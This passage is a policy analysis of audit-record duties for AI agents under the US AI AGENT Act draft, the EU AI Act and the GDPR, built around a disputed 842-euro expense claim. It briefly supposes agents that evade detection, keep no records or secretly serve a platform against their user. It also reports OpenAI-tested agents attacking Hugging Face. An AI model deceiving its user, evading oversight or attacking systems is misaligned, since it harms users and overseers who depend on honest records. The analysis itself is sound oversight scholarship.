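The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June to collect comments. The draft is mainly intended to promote competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States to provide an interface that lets a user's chosen agent do whatever the user can do on the platform. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who appoints her own agent to manage her purchases.

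The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) defines a custodial user agent as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The company that offers the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agent would have to follow the user's directions, avoid benefiting itself at her expense, and never keep her data for advertising or profiling. It would also have to "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to her on request. No contract or consent could waive these duties.

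The draft doesn't limit the records to actions on large platforms. If Mara's agent also shopped for her on Amazon, the draft, read literally, would require it to record all three steps of her expense claim. But the draft doesn't specify what a record must contain or how long the agent must keep it. The entry "submitted an expense claim", with no amount, might be enough.

An agent that hid from sites and kept no records could also fall outside the definition of a custodial user agent, since it would be neither transparent nor documented. It arguably wouldn't then have the duty to keep records. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user, as Perplexity's Comet does. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) says agents would have to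 make their authorisation clear to the sites they visit, which is close to what Amazon wants from Perplexity. A platform could refuse an unregistered agent only if it detected the agent first.

The draft treats a user who runs her own agent as a provider too. If Mara ran an open-source agent on her laptop, she would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. The FTC could let her register by declaring that she complies, so she might have little paperwork to do. But she would then be legally required to keep records and supply them to herself, which would protect nobody.

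### Who could check the agent's records

Mara could search the records for a claim of 842 euros. Suppose she found one marked "approved by user" and denied having approved it. She would have the same problem as with Muse's audit trail, because the company that offers the agent could have written the record to suit its own interests.

The draft would let the FTC recognise independent certification bodies, which would publish standards and periodically assess agents against them. No single agent company or large platform could own such a body or supply most of its revenue, but the industry as a whole could supply all of it. The FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with its duties unless someone showed otherwise. An assessor can check whether the logging software generally works, but can't confirm that a particular entry about Mara's claim is accurate. The presumption might make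 her case harder, since most of the evidence she would need to rebut it would be in the company's records.

Users could also complain to the FTC, which would have its usual powers to investigate. It would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a company that failed to keep records for 100,000 people would risk a very large fine. Goodman warns that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can dismiss its commissioners. This matters because the FTC would decide which agents may use the interface.

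The interface could provide a better check. Every request an agent made through it would reach the platform's servers, and the FTC would have to make rules to ensure that platforms could verify the requests. Amazon could then keep its own log of what a registered agent had done, and a user could compare it with the agent's records. If either company changed an entry, the other's log might contradict it. However, the draft doesn't require platforms to keep such a log or show it to users, and the log wouldn't cover what an agent did with files on a laptop.

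The quality of the agent's own records would depend partly on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Within 180 days of the law's enactment, NIST would have to identify open protocols, or write model standards if none existed, for several parts of an agent's work, including permissions with a limited scope, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and "auditable records of actions". Davis Wright Tremaine expects NIST might draw on work by the IETF and other standards groups. AP2's mandates would be another plausible starting point. A standard that required an outside witness or the platform's signature would make the records much more convincing, but the draft doesn't oblige agents to follow NIST's standards, so the FTC would have to add that requirement to its rules.

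Goodman doubts that the technology is ready, because the proposal needs reliable records of what an agent did and why, and a model's written reasoning doesn't yet reliably explain its actions. When several agents work together, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Her objection is stronger for records of why an agent acted than for records of what it did. Ordinary software can record that the model requested a claim for 842 euros, and the draft requires no more than that. But the agent would also have a duty to follow its user's directions, and nobody could judge whether it had done so without knowing what the user had asked for. The draft should therefore have required the records to include the user's instructions.

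### When the user has ordered deletion

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* describes an exception to the duty to provide records for those that the user had previously told the agent to delete. This protection is valuable because a record of everything an agent did could include Mara's medical appointments and bank payments as well as her hotel stay.

The exception also makes the records less useful in a dispute. Mara could inflate a claim herself, order the agent to delete the record and then blame the agent. Or the company could remove an embarrassing entry and say she had ordered the deletion. The draft doesn't require the company to keep proof of her order, such as a request signed with a key that only she controlled. If the company also kept a salted hash of the deleted entry, Mara could later show that her own copy was genuine without the company having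 to keep the contents.

It is also unclear whether Mara could tell the agent on the first day to delete its records as soon as each task ended. The exception seems to allow this, but the ban on waivers suggests that she can't give up her records in advance. If such an instruction were valid, a company could avoid the duty by putting one in its sign-up form. The FTC could prevent that by accepting only a deletion setting that the user had turned on herself.

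### From the June draft to S. 5051

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) presents it as part of a larger package of AI laws. The bill seems largely unchanged from the June draft. Its official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), shows the same title, the same 25-page length and references to the same sections of federal law.

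Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill also includes the main duties from the draft, but describes the records as "real-time auditable records". In the draft, the word "auditable" appears only in NIST's instructions. The firm may have been summarising, but the word would matter if it were part of the duty itself, because a company would struggle to call its records auditable if it could edit them without leaving a trace.

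The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee with no cosponsors, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which would be unusually fast for a bill with one sponsor. Warner could then introduce it again. The bill leaves open who would pay for an agent's mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. Even a perfect record of that booking would not settle whether the user, the hotel or the agent's maker should pay the extra cost.

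### The EU's logging rules

The AI Act divides the work between two parties. Its "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and its "deployer" uses the system for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. Suppose that the company whose servers run the model also sells Mara's agent, so that it is the provider in both senses. For a high-risk system, the duties would be as follows:

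| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses almost the same wording for providers.

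The logs are mainly for safety. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, they must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor how the system works. Someone in Mara's position could benefit from them too, but Article 12 doesn't give her a right to see them, whereas the AI AGENT Act would let her request her agent's records.

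Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or an outside witness, so a system can record events automatically and still let an administrator edit the records afterwards. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* sensibly advises companies to ask whether their logs can survive tampering. Help Net Security puts the maximum penalty at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

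### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies an agent as high-risk based on its purpose, regardless of whether its tools run on a server or a laptop. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which according to National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

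The employment category includes systems that select job applicants, help decide on promotions or dismissals, or monitor and evaluate workers. An agent that ranks applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that fills in Mara's expense form at her request normally would not, even though she uses it for work. A company can also make a general agent high-risk by using it for one of these purposes, and may then take on the provider's duties.

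As of December 2026, the EU AI Act doesn't yet require anybody to keep these logs. The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. National Law Review reports that the new date for uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms this and gives 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Help Net Security's article gives the old date because it predates the amendment.

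### A log that nobody has to keep

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk agent has to build in logging, but it has to keep only the logs it controls. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen explains that deployers also have to keep the logs they control. If an agent writes its log only on the user's laptop and neither the provider nor the deployer controls that file, neither has to keep it, and the user can delete it.

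An employer that manages its staff's laptops can usually copy the files on them and stop people from deleting those files, so it probably controls an agent's log there, but probably not one on a laptop that an employee bought herself. A provider whose software could retrieve or delete the log remotely might also have control, even if it had never looked at the file. The provider certainly controls its own record of the model's output and the tool results it received, so it would have to keep any such logs for a high-risk system.

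This limit protects privacy, because without it a provider might have to copy the log of every local action to its own servers to preserve it. But the limit also gives companies a reason to leave logs on users' devices, where they have no duty to keep them. The user would then have the best evidence and be free to destroy it, so an investigator would have to ask for it quickly.

### What data protection law adds

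The GDPR applies to agents whether or not they are high-risk. Its principle of data minimisation allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A log for checking an expense claim needs the amount, the time and a salted hash of the receipt, but rarely the whole bank page. Minimisation can limit what goes into a log even when the AI Act sets how long the company must keep it.

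The right to erasure is harder to combine with a minimum retention period. The AI Act's six months apply unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR gives people no right to erasure where a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation. Each law thus seems to make an exception for the other. Under the most workable reading, a company should refuse to erase a necessary log entry during the six months, but should erase anything it never needed to collect. After the six months, it would need another reason to keep the entry. A pending legal claim can be one, because the GDPR also exempts data that a company needs to establish or defend such a claim. Warner's draft has no similar exception to a user's deletion order. When a company must erase an entry from a tamper-evident log, it could destroy the encryption key, as Zhang proposes for PunkGo.

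The household exemption may not cover Mara's work expenses, and it applies to people, not to the companies that serve them. Even if she used an agent only to plan a family holiday, the provider would have to comply with the GDPR for the messages that reached its servers. Her employer can't rely on the exemption for the portal's records either.

### For and against compulsory records

The strongest reason to make records compulsory is that the company best placed to keep them may prefer not to. A company that suspects its agent makes serious mistakes has little incentive to collect evidence of them, and few users can negotiate better terms. Goodman points out that an audit trail could also reveal an agent that secretly worked for a platform against its user. A regulator with records from thousands of users might notice that an agent favours a certain shop, which a single user is unlikely to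 detect.

Records also help after serious incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR needed some record of the exchange to count them. If the agents had run on users' laptops, investigators might have had to collect the evidence from hundreds of people.

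The privacy objection is that an agent's records can reveal more than those of any single site. Mara's bank has records of her payments, her clinic has records of her appointments and her employer has records of her travel. An agent that handles all three could combine them in one log. Thieves could steal that log, and a court could order the company to hand it over, as the publishers' case against OpenAI showed for stored chats. Requiring companies to keep complete logs on their servers would also remove much of the benefit of running tools locally.

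The objection is strongest for actions that only read something. A list of every page and file the agent opened would be risky for Mara and rarely useful to anyone else. She may want it herself, for example to find out whether the agent opened her medical letter, but a log on her laptop would be enough for that. The case for a duty to keep records is stronger when an agent submits a claim or makes a payment, because other people then rely on the action and may lose money, and because those records can be short.

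Both laws leave room for keeping the records on the user's device. Warner's draft requires the agent to maintain the records but doesn't require the company to hold them on its servers, so a log on the user's laptop might be enough. Legislators could also require the provider to act as a witness to that log by storing its latest root hash after each submission or payment. This would make a local record much more useful than either law requires.

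### The claim for 842 euros

Suppose the expense portal of Mara's employer receives the inflated claim and she blames the agent. The AI AGENT Act, if it were in force and applied to her, wouldn't require the portal to offer an interface, because an employer's expense system has far fewer than 50 million US customers. The duty to keep records might still apply if the same agent was authorised to use a large platform. Mara could then request the records and check what amount the model had requested. Her employer would have no right to them under the draft, so it would have to get them from Mara or through a court order. If she had told the agent to delete its records that evening, there might be nothing to request.

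The EU's logging rules wouldn't cover Mara's agent even after December 2027, because filling in an expense form isn't a high-risk use. They could cover her employer's system if it used AI to scan claims for signs of dishonest staff, since that might count as monitoring and evaluating workers, which is a high-risk use. The employer would then have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system, and keep any logs it controls. Mara might therefore learn more about why the system had flagged her claim than about how her agent had produced it.

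Even those logs could be gone before an auditor looked at the year's expenses. If Mara filed the claim on 10 January 2028 and the employer kept logs for exactly six months, they could be deleted after 10 July. The employer could be in breach if the AI system's purpose required keeping them longer. Bookkeeping rules usually require companies to keep expense claims for years, so an auditor would still find the claim for 842 euros, but perhaps no record of who or what had entered the amount.
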